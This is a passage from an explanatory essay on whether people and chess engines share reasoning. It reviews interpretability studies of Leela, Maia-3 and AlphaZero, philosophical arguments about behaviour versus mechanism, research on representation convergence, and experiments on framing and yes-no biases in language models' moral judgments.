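Probes can find only the concepts researchers think to look for. Monroe and colleagues tried a more open-ended method on an early copy of Maia-3. They trained a second model, called a transcoder, to reproduce what two middle layers compute using a large set of features, only some of which are active at a time. They then looked at the positions and squares where a feature was most active and tried to describe what these had in common.

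Many of the 8,192 features correspond to familiar chess ideas. One is active on squares where a knight can give check. Another is active on an enemy knight pinned by a bishop, so that moving the knight would expose a more valuable piece behind it. Monroe and colleagues annotated the first features in each layer. The features are in arbitrary order, so they did not pick only the clearest examples. In their 38 descriptions, they call six features "not interpretable" and a seventh only partly interpretable.

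That is a high success rate, but Monroe and colleagues call the work preliminary. They chose these two layers partly because these seemed the easiest to interpret, and they described each feature using only its strongest activations. Maia-3 learned from human games, so finding human concepts in it is less surprising than finding them in AlphaZero.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to Leela and checked some of their descriptions against exact rules. One feature marks squares that the player's own knight can reach. The rule held 100% of the time when the feature was active, but the feature was active in only 61% of the cases that fit the rule. For a feature that marks checkmate threats by the enemy queen, the figures were 67% and 10%.

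Lin and colleagues attribute the low coverage to features that are narrower than their descriptions. Leela may have several features for what a player would call a checkmate threat, each for a particular kind of threat. The human term can then describe each feature fairly well even though the network divides up positions differently than a player would.

### Does the network use what it represents?

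To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the network's choice changes. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues did this with Leela's policy network, without its usual search, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They found the first evidence of this kind that a chess network had learned to look ahead.

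The researchers used puzzles with a single winning move. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. A player who calculates would see the rook move before choosing the knight move. The researchers kept 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not, because simple rules of thumb were less likely to solve these.

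This network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes it possible to intervene on one square at a time. The method is called activation patching:

1. Make a small change to the puzzle, such as removing a piece, that greatly affects Leela's preferred move but hardly affects the weaker network's.
2. Run the network on the original and the changed position.
3. Run the original again, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed position.
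4. Measure how far the probability of the correct move falls.

The square where the player's next piece would land, h4 in the example, was unusually important. Patching it in the tenth layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the square that differed in the changed position, reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to about 37%.

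Jenner and colleagues also found a part of the network that often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting a single number there to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe was 92% accurate at predicting where the player's next move would land, compared with 15% for a copy of the network with random weights.

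This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone, because changing the information changed the choice. But it applies to difficult puzzles that the network solved, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They also did not work out the network's full procedure or test whether it compares different lines of play.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, filled part of that gap. In puzzles with an alternative line, disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found traces of the player's moves up to the seventh move ahead, counting both sides' moves (the player's own fourth), although a probe predicted that move poorly. The results varied a lot with the type of position, and some parts of the network that mattered in one type had little effect in another.

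Neither study found a clear separate effect from the squares of the opponent's replies. People normally have to consider those replies when they calculate, so this may be a real difference between machines and people. But the replies in these puzzles are often obvious, and Cruz's probes did find some information about them.

### When the network finds the move and plays another

Even if a procedure works inside the network, it may not determine the network's move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined which move the same Leela network would choose if they cut off its calculation after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. On these puzzles, the network still performed the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found.

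About 87% of the missed solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these puzzles. They adjusted the activations to make the network emphasise reducing the opponent's threats less. This recovered the correct move in 71.7% of the missed puzzles.

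On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjustment also raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network newly solved 519 puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. Random adjustments had much less effect.

This is good evidence that a preference for safety influences Leela's choices. It is weaker evidence that Leela has a human concept of safety, because the researchers looked for changes to the activations that would make the network less likely to choose moves that score well on Stockfish's formula for threats. Such a change could work even if the network evaluates danger in a way no player would recognise.

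### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People may lack some concepts that a network uses. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four of the world's top grandmasters.

They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activations that satisfied this condition at every step:

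v · z(chosen line) ≥ v · z(rejected line)

The product v · z is larger when the activations z point more strongly in the direction v. So if v represents a concept, the concept is at least as strong in the chosen line as in the rejected one. The researchers reversed the inequality for concepts that AlphaZero avoids.

Most of these directions did not lead to useful lessons. The researchers trained an earlier copy of AlphaZero on example positions for each concept, then checked whether it chose the later version's moves in other examples. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the rest because those concepts did not seem new enough. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from AlphaZero's own games than from human games.

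That test of novelty is indirect because it measures how AlphaZero's network responds to human games, not what the players know. A concept that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use could pass it.

The grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves and took a second test. They found AlphaZero's moves more often on the second test, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans behind them. Only four players took part, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Some of it could have come from learning to expect unusual moves.

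In one example, most players would continue their attack on the king's side of the board by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn to associate certain concepts with certain kinds of position, while AlphaZero applies concepts more flexibly. If so, a grandmaster and AlphaZero could share many concepts but apply different ones in the same position.

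The study also gives some evidence that AlphaZero uses these concepts, because its moves fitted a concept better when the researchers strengthened that concept's direction inside the network. The researchers ran no equivalent test on the grandmasters. A grandmaster who learned to play the queen to c1 might have had a different reason for it than AlphaZero, so the grandmasters' improvement again shows only that their moves agreed more with AlphaZero's.

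### Are the steps the same?

People and Leela's network both look ahead, but the network seems to organise it differently. Lin and colleagues traced how Leela arrived at several candidate moves and found that the calculations ran largely in parallel. Players who think aloud describe one line after another. They may also compare moves in parallel before becoming aware of them, but thinking aloud would not reveal that.

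In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, White could checkmate at once with the queen, but Leela's policy assigned that move a probability of only 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it assigned to a pawn capture. The researchers traced this to features that overestimated the importance of defending a pawn on g2. A person who saw the checkmate would have no reason to consider the pawn, because checkmate ends the game.

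*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) reports a possible similarity between Maia-3 and people. Litman raised Maia-3's rating input from 700 to 2500 without changing its weights. At each setting, Litman removed the network's 128 attention heads, which move information between squares, one at a time. The resulting change in a move's score showed how much each head contributed to that score.

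At higher ratings, the average contribution came from later layers of the eight-layer network. For forks, in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once, the shift was 0.88 layers with a knight and about 0.5 with a pawn, bishop or rook. Litman compares this with evidence that people plan further ahead as they become more expert.

The comparison is loose because later layers don't correspond to later moves. If the shift reflected planning further ahead, it should be larger for checkmate in three moves than for checkmate in one. Litman found no clear difference between the two after subtracting the shift for the best other move in the same position. Even blunders and quiet moves shifted to later layers.

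The evidence about people is much less precise. Chase and Simon's memory experiments are perhaps the closest thing to a probe. They suggest which pieces a master stores together, but not whether the master uses those groups to choose a move. The nearest equivalent to activation patching is to make players hurry or count backwards while they choose. This disrupts calculation as a whole, whereas Jenner and colleagues could change the information about a single square.

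Researchers could make the comparison more direct by asking strong players to think aloud about the puzzles in which Leela's network finds the right move, a sacrifice, but then plays a safe move instead. If the players often mentioned the sacrifice and then rejected it as too risky, their steps would partly match the network's. If they overlooked the sacrifice, they would be making the same mistake as the network by different steps.

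## When is the same choice evidence of the same reasoning?

Few studies compare the steps of people and machines directly, so most claims about shared reasoning start from matching choices. The simplest argument goes like this:

1. If a person and an engine share reasoning, they will tend to choose the same moves.
2. They choose the same moves.
3. Therefore, they share reasoning.

The argument is invalid because an engine that copies its moves from a book would also make the second statement true. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent.

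In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) find the same mistake in research that compares neural networks with brains. Researchers often write as if a network that correlates with brain scans must do what the brain does, though Guest and Martin doubt that anyone believes this when it is stated plainly. The defensible claim is the converse, that if a network does what people do, it should correlate with data from people.

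They also point out that researchers don't apply the rule when it is inconvenient. If a correlation guaranteed human-like processing, a network that processed pictures differently from people could not give answers that correlate with theirs. Yet networks that usually agree with people can mistake a panda for a gibbon after a change to the picture that no person would notice. Researchers then usually adjust the network or its training and still treat the correlation as evidence.

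Guest and Martin compare the situation to two clocks with identical faces, one driven by cogs and the other by a microchip. Both show the right time, but you would learn nothing about the inside of one by opening the other.

Scientists can reply that they claim only that a match makes shared processing more likely, not that it proves it. Guest and Martin accept that a word like "may" makes the argument probabilistic, but they warn that it still needs a true premise about how matches and mechanisms are related. In an example they borrow from the philosopher John Norton, the melting point of one sample of a chemical element holds for every sample, but the melting point of one piece of wax does not hold for all wax, because waxes are different mixtures. The two arguments have the same form, and only the facts about elements and wax make one of them good. In chess, the relevant fact is how often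 players with different methods choose the same move.

### How much should a match count?

A match is evidence for shared reasoning to the extent that it is more likely with shared reasoning than without it. Bayes' rule gives the exact relationship:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the result if they share reasoning / chance if they do not)

Suppose someone starts with even odds, or a 50% probability that a person and an engine share the relevant reasoning. In one position the person plays a popular, good move. In another, the person makes a rare and specific error, such as moving a particular knight to a square where it gets trapped. With invented but reasonable chances, the engine's choice would change the probability as follows:

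| Person's move | Engine's move | Chance if they share reasoning | Chance if they do not | Probability of shared reasoning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular good move | Same | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |
| Popular good move | Different | 0.1 | 0.2 | 33% |
| Rare, specific error | Same | 0.4 | 0.02 | 95% |
| Rare, specific error | Different | 0.6 | 0.98 | 38% |

Matching on the popular move is weak evidence of the same reasoning, because most competent players would choose it. A mismatch on that move would be more informative than a match. The shared error is strong evidence because hardly anyone who reasons differently would make it, even though a player with the same reasoning would repeat it only 40% of the time.

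The starting probability matters too. Someone who initially put the probability of shared reasoning at 1% would raise it to only 17% after seeing the shared error. They might have good reasons for starting that low, such as knowing that the engine searches millions of positions.

The 0.02 is also right only if copying is very unlikely. Suppose that, if the two do not share reasoning, there is a 10% chance that whoever wrote the engine's opening book copied the error from human games. The chance of a match without shared reasoning then rises to about 12%, and the final probability of shared reasoning falls from 95% to 77%. This is a realistic worry, since Donninger and Lorenz complained that commercial books made engines repeat the failures of weaker players.

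Matches that are each weak evidence can add up, but only if each one adds new information. Ten matches on popular moves would raise the probability of the same reasoning from 50% to about 76% if they were independent. If all ten came from one opening book, they would count for little more than one match. A million games can therefore give a very precise figure for agreement and still be weak evidence about reasoning.

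Researchers rarely know the probabilities they would need for a real calculation, but they can estimate some of them, for example by measuring how often two people agree. Levene and Bar-Ilan did not measure this.

### A machine that looks up every answer

At least in principle, a machine could match human behaviour perfectly with almost no reasoning. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold an hour-long typed conversation as sensibly as a person. Its programmers first list every conversation of that length in which at least one side makes sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It searches the list again after each reply. Block says this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking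 in advance.

Block also tells of a man who plays two grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the two are playing each other. Every move he makes is a grandmaster's move, but he doesn't need to know any chess strategy. A colleague told Block that the story is true.

The obvious objection to the conversation machine is its size. By Block's rough figures, it would have to list 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. But a merely conceivable machine is much less relevant to someone weighing evidence about a real program. If a program answers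 well in a huge range of new situations, it is very unlikely to be looking up its answers in a table, because the table would be too large to store.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested changing the definition so that sensible responses count as intelligence only if the system avoids an exponential explosion of search. Block replied that this change supports his own view, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the system. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues instead that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

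Block imagines Martians who talk and act like people but process information very differently, and says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. A chess engine could likewise be intelligent without sharing any of a grandmaster's reasoning.

An opening book works like a small piece of Block's machine. Someone else chose the moves beforehand, and the engine looks them up. But the book is very incomplete. If an opponent had 30 legal moves at every turn, a book with an answer to every sequence of ten opposing moves would need about 590 trillion lines. Deep Blue's hand-made book had about 4,000 positions. An opponent can therefore play an odd move that isn't in the book, and the engine then has to calculate. Nobody could do this to Block's machine within the hour, because it has a stored reply to anything a person could say in that time.

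Endgame tables come closer to Block's machine. They cover every position with a small number of pieces, so no move by the opponent can take the program outside the table. A program computed their answers by working backwards from finished games, whereas the answers in Block's list come from human judgment. By Block's standard, that difference would not make the lookup intelligent. He says his machine would be just as unintelligent if its list had appeared by cosmic accident, because what it does with the list is so simple.

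A grandmaster who recalls a memorised reply and an engine that reads one from its book both retrieve a stored move. But this similarity is not evidence of how either would judge a position they had not stored.

### When different choices hide similar abilities

Different behaviour also doesn't always mean different reasoning. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, separates what a system knows (competence) from what it does on a given occasion (performance). For example, babies stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at a supported one, so they apparently expect things to fall. They seem to drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity.

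Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. One is to give the machine a person's limits. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to notice can make an image-recognition network call a cat a dog. In one experiment, researchers looked for changes that would fool networks even when the pictures were first filtered through a model of the human retina. The changes that worked also made the cat look more like a dog to people, at least when they saw the picture only briefly.

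Another way is to give people the same limits as the machine. An image-labelling network has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so it cannot answer "black and white stripes". Such networks had labelled patterns of visual noise, with high confidence, as things like "crossword puzzle", which seemed absurd. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same kinds of labels, people's choices matched the network's more often than chance would predict.

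Sometimes people and machines need different versions of a task for a fair comparison. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a picture, but their accuracy drops sharply when the piece is below a critical size. The accuracy of networks seemed to decline gradually, but the researchers had chosen the pieces using tests on people. When another team chose pieces using tests on a network, the network's accuracy also dropped sharply.

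Some differences survive these checks. Firestone describes nine networks that performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. The limits of human eyesight could not explain the gap, since people did better, and neither could the response options, since both sides had the same two answers to choose from. But the failure shows only that those networks did not learn the task, so it would be risky to conclude that a whole class of networks lacks the ability. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found that feedback mechanisms might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks, contrary to earlier suggestions.

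Firestone's point applies to chess. When Zegners and colleagues weakened Stockfish to the level of professional players, they removed one difference in constraints but left others. Pleiss and colleagues gave language models each position as a line of text, and the models often named illegal moves. Most people would probably make more illegal moves too if they had to read the position that way and could not set up a board. Testing people under those conditions would show how much of the gap between them and the models comes from the format.

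When a player and an engine work under different constraints, they are more likely to choose different moves even if they reason the same way, so disagreement is weaker evidence that they reason differently. Suppose a player in a hurry and an engine with plenty of time would agree on a certain kind of move 50% of the time if they shared a heuristic, and 40% if they did not. If the probability that they shared one was 50% to begin with, a mismatch would lower it to only about 45%.

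### Does it matter what produced the pattern?

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) offers a way to defend the claim that people and engines share heuristics even if their internal steps differ. Dennett argues that a pattern is real, and not just in the eye of the observer, if it allows a shorter description of the data than a list of every item.

He illustrates this with a picture of 900 black and white dots that form five dark bars. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits of information. If a few dots are out of place, a description such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots" is still much shorter, so the bars are real despite the noise. With too many exceptions, the description is no longer shorter than the list, and the pattern is gone.

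The same pattern of bars can come from different processes. Dennett made some by drawing sharp edges and adding random dots, and others by scattering dots around five centres and then increasing the contrast. A careful observer could tell the two kinds apart by where their edges fall, but Dennett argues it can still be rational to ignore the difference and describe both as bars.

His chess example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, someone could arrange the cells into a computer that plays chess. An observer could predict its next move by tracking a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, but it would be vastly easier to treat the arrangement as a chess player and work out its best move. This method would sometimes fail, because the program might play badly.

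On this view, "control the centre" could be a real pattern in the play of both a grandmaster and an engine if it helps predict both. The engine would not need to contain that rule. Dennett notes that birds' wings follow the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. This is a good reply to the claim that two players share a heuristic only if both contain the same instruction.

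Dennett's view makes it easier for an engine and a person to share a heuristic, but harder to say which one they share. He accepts that two descriptions of the same person can both predict well over the long run yet differ on important cases, with no deeper fact to decide between them. "Control the centre" and "bring out your pieces quickly" might predict an engine's openings equally well, in which case there would be no single answer to which heuristic it shared with people.

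The pattern also has to hold when the starting position changes. "Usually opens with 1.e4" describes many people and engines in ordinary chess. When Chess960 shuffles the starting pieces, people still favour moves they have used before, while an engine that relies on search and has no opening book calculates its moves from scratch. A pattern that predicts both players' moves only from the standard starting position is real, but it covers very little of what they do.

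### Do capable systems represent the world alike?

Machine-learning research offers another reason to expect that similar choices come from similar processing. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, they represent things in increasingly similar ways, even if one learned from pictures and another from text. A network's representation of an input is the set of activations it produces for that input. Huh and colleagues suggest that representations become more similar because all these networks are modelling the same world.

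*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that representations converge "overwhelming" and extends the claim to the human brain, though it says there is no consensus on what they converge to. If strong chess players of every kind also came to represent positions alike, we would have reason to consider shared reasoning more likely even before comparing their moves.

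One way to measure how similarly two models represent their inputs is to compare neighbours. Researchers might give an image network 1,000 pictures and a language model their captions. For each picture, they find the ten others that the image network represents most similarly, then do the same for its caption in the language model and count how many of the ten match. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of inputs. In this example, that is 10/999, or about 1%.

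Other measures compare the overall arrangement of all the inputs, and for many of these the score expected by chance rises with the number of activations. Researchers also often compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so a close match by chance is more likely between deeper networks. Larger networks can therefore seem to converge when they don't.

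Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling which inputs were paired and recalculating the scores. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall arrangement disappeared. The networks still matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) consider the question of overall convergence open. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, they show that the correction can itself remove the trend when researchers apply it to the best match over layers. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

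Researchers could ask chess masters which positions in a set are most alike, then check whether a network represents the same positions as similar. A match would suggest that the masters and the network classify positions in similar ways, but it would not show that they use this classification to choose moves, or use it in the same way. A network may not act on everything it computes. Leela's network, for example, sometimes favours a winning sacrifice in a middle layer and then plays a different move.

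The match might also hold only for the positions tested. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that two representations can have the same structure on one set of inputs and differ on others. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to the further step of inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, and suggests that a stronger hypothesis may need to analyse representations through the tasks they serve.

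### What does "reasoning" name?

Part of this disagreement is about the level of description. "Reasoning" can mean a pattern in someone's choices or the steps that produce them, much like the distinction between weak and strong equivalence. In the first sense, a grandmaster and an engine share some reasoning whenever the same short description predicts both players' choices. In the second sense, predicting their choices is not enough, as Guest and Martin's clock example shows. Neither use of the word is wrong. A claim of shared reasoning is misleading only if it uses evidence about the pattern to draw a conclusion about the steps.

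*Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025) takes an intermediate position. It treats inference as a transition from some representations to another that can be judged rational or irrational. Inference need not be conscious or use anything like language, so some artificial systems might be capable of it. On this account, a player and a network could both infer that a king is in danger, but through different steps. The player might imagine the next few moves, while the network combines thousands of activations.

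The two sides also disagree about untested cases. Block argues that two systems could behave the same way in every possible case and still differ in whether they are intelligent. Dennett thinks new cases matter because they test whether a pattern still predicts behavior, and he accepts occasional failures if the description is simple enough.

In practice, nobody has tested every case, so even someone who cares only about predicting behaviour has a reason to study the process behind it. Understanding the process helps to show where a pattern will break down. For example, anyone who knows that an engine is using an opening book can predict that it will behave differently after an unusual move, which they couldn't tell from its record of book moves alone.

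### What an informative test would look like

Suppose researchers suspect that club players and an engine share a heuristic of preferring moves that attack the enemy king. They could start with positions that have at least three moves of nearly equal strength, only one of which attacks the king. If the players and the engine still chose the attacking move, its strength could not explain their agreement.

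Researchers would also have to rule out a common source for the matching choices. The engine should have learned by self-play and have no opening book, and the players should not have trained with it. Unfamiliar positions, perhaps reached from shuffled starting positions, would make it harder for the engine or the players to rely on memory.

The attack should fail in some of the positions. The researchers could then record whether the person and the engine make the same wrong move, not just whether both go wrong. They should also record how long people think and how much the engine searches before each move.

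An engine's rate of agreement with people needs a baseline. With three equally good moves, two players who chose among them at random would match a third of the time. Agreement between pairs of people is a more useful comparison. If two people chose the same move in 50% of the positions, an engine that matched people in 48% would be almost as close to them as they are to each other, while one that matched them in 35% would be barely above chance.

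Finally, the researchers should change the reasoning process and see whether the choices change. They could weaken the engine's information about threats to the enemy king while changing as little else as possible. They could ask some players to list the defender's resources before choosing a move, and others to list something irrelevant, such as the pawns on white squares. If the engine and the first group both gave up the attack in the same positions, and the second group did not, a shared heuristic would become much more likely. The intervention on people is cruder, because asking about defence may change more than one thought and might also hint at the answer the researchers want.

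No published chess study seems to combine all of these features. Jenner and colleagues changed information inside a network but did not compare it with people. Zegners and colleagues compared people with an engine of similar strength but did not intervene on either. A study that did both should also state in advance how likely each result would be with and without a shared heuristic. Otherwise, researchers could decide after seeing a match that it would have been very unlikely without one.

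## What carries over to other work that people share with AI?

Chess openings make it unusually easy to compare people with machines, because a strong engine can score any move and nobody disputes the result of a game. A moral dilemma has no agreed best answer, so researchers can't count errors. A medical scan usually has a right answer, but it may not be known for months. A shared mistake can also do more harm in medicine than in chess, because a patient may go untreated if a doctor and an AI system both miss a tumour.

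Outside chess, many questions have several defensible answers, so convergence often explains less of the agreement between people and AI. A common source can explain more of it, because general language models learn from text full of human answers, including reports of psychology experiments. AlphaZero's designers ruled out copying by training it through self-play, which needs rules that determine who won. No such rules exist for deciding whether to report a colleague's misconduct, so researchers can't rule out copying there in the same way.

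Many researchers therefore look for biases instead of wrong answers. If someone gives conflicting answers to two versions of the same question, something other than the facts has influenced at least one answer, even if nobody knows which is right.

### Moral advice that depends on the wording

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared people's moral judgments with those of language models in four experiments, published in *PNAS* in 2025 and described in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). In the first experiment, 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices, and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. The models had to emulate people's decisions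 or advise on them, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*.

People often prefer doing nothing to taking an action that could cause harm, which psychologists call omission bias. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. They also tended to answer "no" whichever way the researchers put the question, which people did not. Such a model might answer "no" to both "Should the country legalise this?" and "Should it stay illegal?" Someone who opposed legalisation and asked only the first question would take the answer as support for their view.

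The models showed both biases again in the second experiment, which used rewritten dilemmas and 474 new participants. They also showed both in a third experiment, which used everyday problems from a Reddit forum, but people showed neither. So the models exaggerated a human bias in some dilemmas and showed it in others where people did not.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models on 20 dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. A model that answers "no" to a yes-or-no question may be rejecting the proposal, but it may also favour the word "no" or the option that comes last. Huang varied these features separately. On the resulting scale, 0 means the answer format has no effect and 1 or −1 means it fully determines the answer. A model that endorsed a course of action 4% of the time when that required "yes" and 95% when it required "no" would score −0.91.

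Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extra reasoning, scored −0.91. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this and the order of the options for −0.21. GPT-5.6-Luna scored only −0.08 on the same test, so it seemed nearly unbiased. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their order, Luna still favoured whichever answer affirmed the question, with a score of 0.42. Every model setup Huang tested had at least one measurable bias of this kind, although Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had only small ones.

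Similar problems affect earlier claims that models and people share moral views. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers, and concluded that previous findings do not hold up. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models did not consistently match people's judgments once the researchers reworded the moral scenarios.

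A simple remedy is to let the model answer in its own words, which gives a more reliable record of what it recommends. Huang did this and had a second model classify the decisions. Classifiers from two companies' model families agreed in 99.3% of the cases they both scored. The decisions were also consistent with the models' ratings of the same options on numerical scales.

### Gains and losses

The framing effect is a well-documented human bias. In the original study, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatened 600 people. One would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. In that version, 72% of people chose the certain option. When the same option was described as 400 certain deaths, only 22% chose it.

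Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave six models four problems of this kind, each in both wordings. In some trials, a model could first read up to four cards with further details about the options, such as cost and timing. The table shows how often each model chose the safe option without cards, and the difference between the two wordings in percentage points:

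| Model | Gain wording, no cards | Loss wording, no cards | Difference, no cards | Difference, up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

(The differences come from unrounded percentages.)

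Whether these models exaggerate the human bias depends on which people we compare them with. Four of the six models showed a larger difference than the 50 points in the classic study. Chandramouli and Gernand also tested 198 students. Among decisions made after opening at most one card, the students' difference was 19 points, smaller than any model's. But the students always saw the gain problems first, and the loss problems were about different topics, so 19 points is a rough figure.

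It's also hard to say why the cards helped most models. Most of the details on the cards counted against the risky option, so a model could have become more consistent just because the safe option now looked better in both wordings.

Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, may lack the bias altogether. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on choices between gambles. The wording had little effect on the reasoning models, some effect on people and a large effect on ordinary conversational models. The leading reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an imaginary player who always takes the higher average payoff. People's choices correlated with that player's at only 0.14, and no leading model's choices correlated with people's at above 0.42.

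These correlations come from variations on only three pairs of gambles, which the researchers picked partly because people depart from the highest average payoff on such problems. A different selection could have made people and reasoning models look more alike. Still, the reasoning models did much better at choosing well, judged by average payoff, than at matching people's choices.

Other tests have given mixed results. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), framing shifted the choices of all seven models in the opposite direction from people's, though the test used only five items per bias. The same models showed anchoring in the same direction as people, letting an initial number influence a later estimate. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models and found behaviour consistent with human biases in 17.8 to 57.3% of situations. With results this varied, a claim that language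 models share the framing effect means little unless it specifies the model and the task.

The same model can seem biased or unbiased depending on whether researchers measure its choices or the probabilities it gives each option. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a model called Jev on a version of the classic problem. Under the loss wording, Jev chose the safe option 97% of the time, down from 100%, but the probability it gave to the risky option rose by about 34 percentage points. A change of that size need not alter the choice if the safe option remains more likely, so a researcher who recorded only choices would have missed most of the effect.

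### How much could models copy from text?

A language model could match a human bias because its training text contains many examples of it. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) points out that models tend to reproduce the most common patterns in that text. Psychology papers and popular books also describe such biases, so a model could even learn the typical result of a famous experiment.

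Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested how text affects loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. They offered GPT-4o a series of coin tosses that would win it $6 or lose it some other amount. They used the bets it accepted to estimate how much weight it gave to losses relative to gains, where 1 means equal weight and 2 means losses count double.

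Without any extra text, GPT-4o's loss-aversion value was 1.09, so it would accept a possible loss of up to about $5.50. After it read the abstract of a review that put people's value at 1.96, its value rose to 1.79, and it would accept a loss of only about $3.35. After an abstract that reported almost no loss aversion, its value was 1.04. Qwen 2.5 moved in the same direction but much less, reaching 1.17 after the first abstract. The reviews described loss aversion as a bias, so the models were following a pattern that the text presented as a mistake.

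In another experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih described two imaginary currencies of equal value to the models and told them that people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas and made similar choices. Anyone would prefer the larger amount, so these choices don't show that people like Tenits better. Yet both models then favoured Tenits in their own choices. They also imitated a group of 43 people about as much as one of 10,583.

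These experiments show that models can pick up a bias from text, but they don't show how much of the models' usual bias comes from text. In the loss-aversion experiment, the researchers told the models to answer using only the information provided. A model might reasonably have taken this as a request to answer as the people in the review would. Reading an abstract just before making a choice also differs from having seen it during training. GPT-4o showed little loss aversion until the researchers supplied the text, although its training data very probably included a great deal about the subject.

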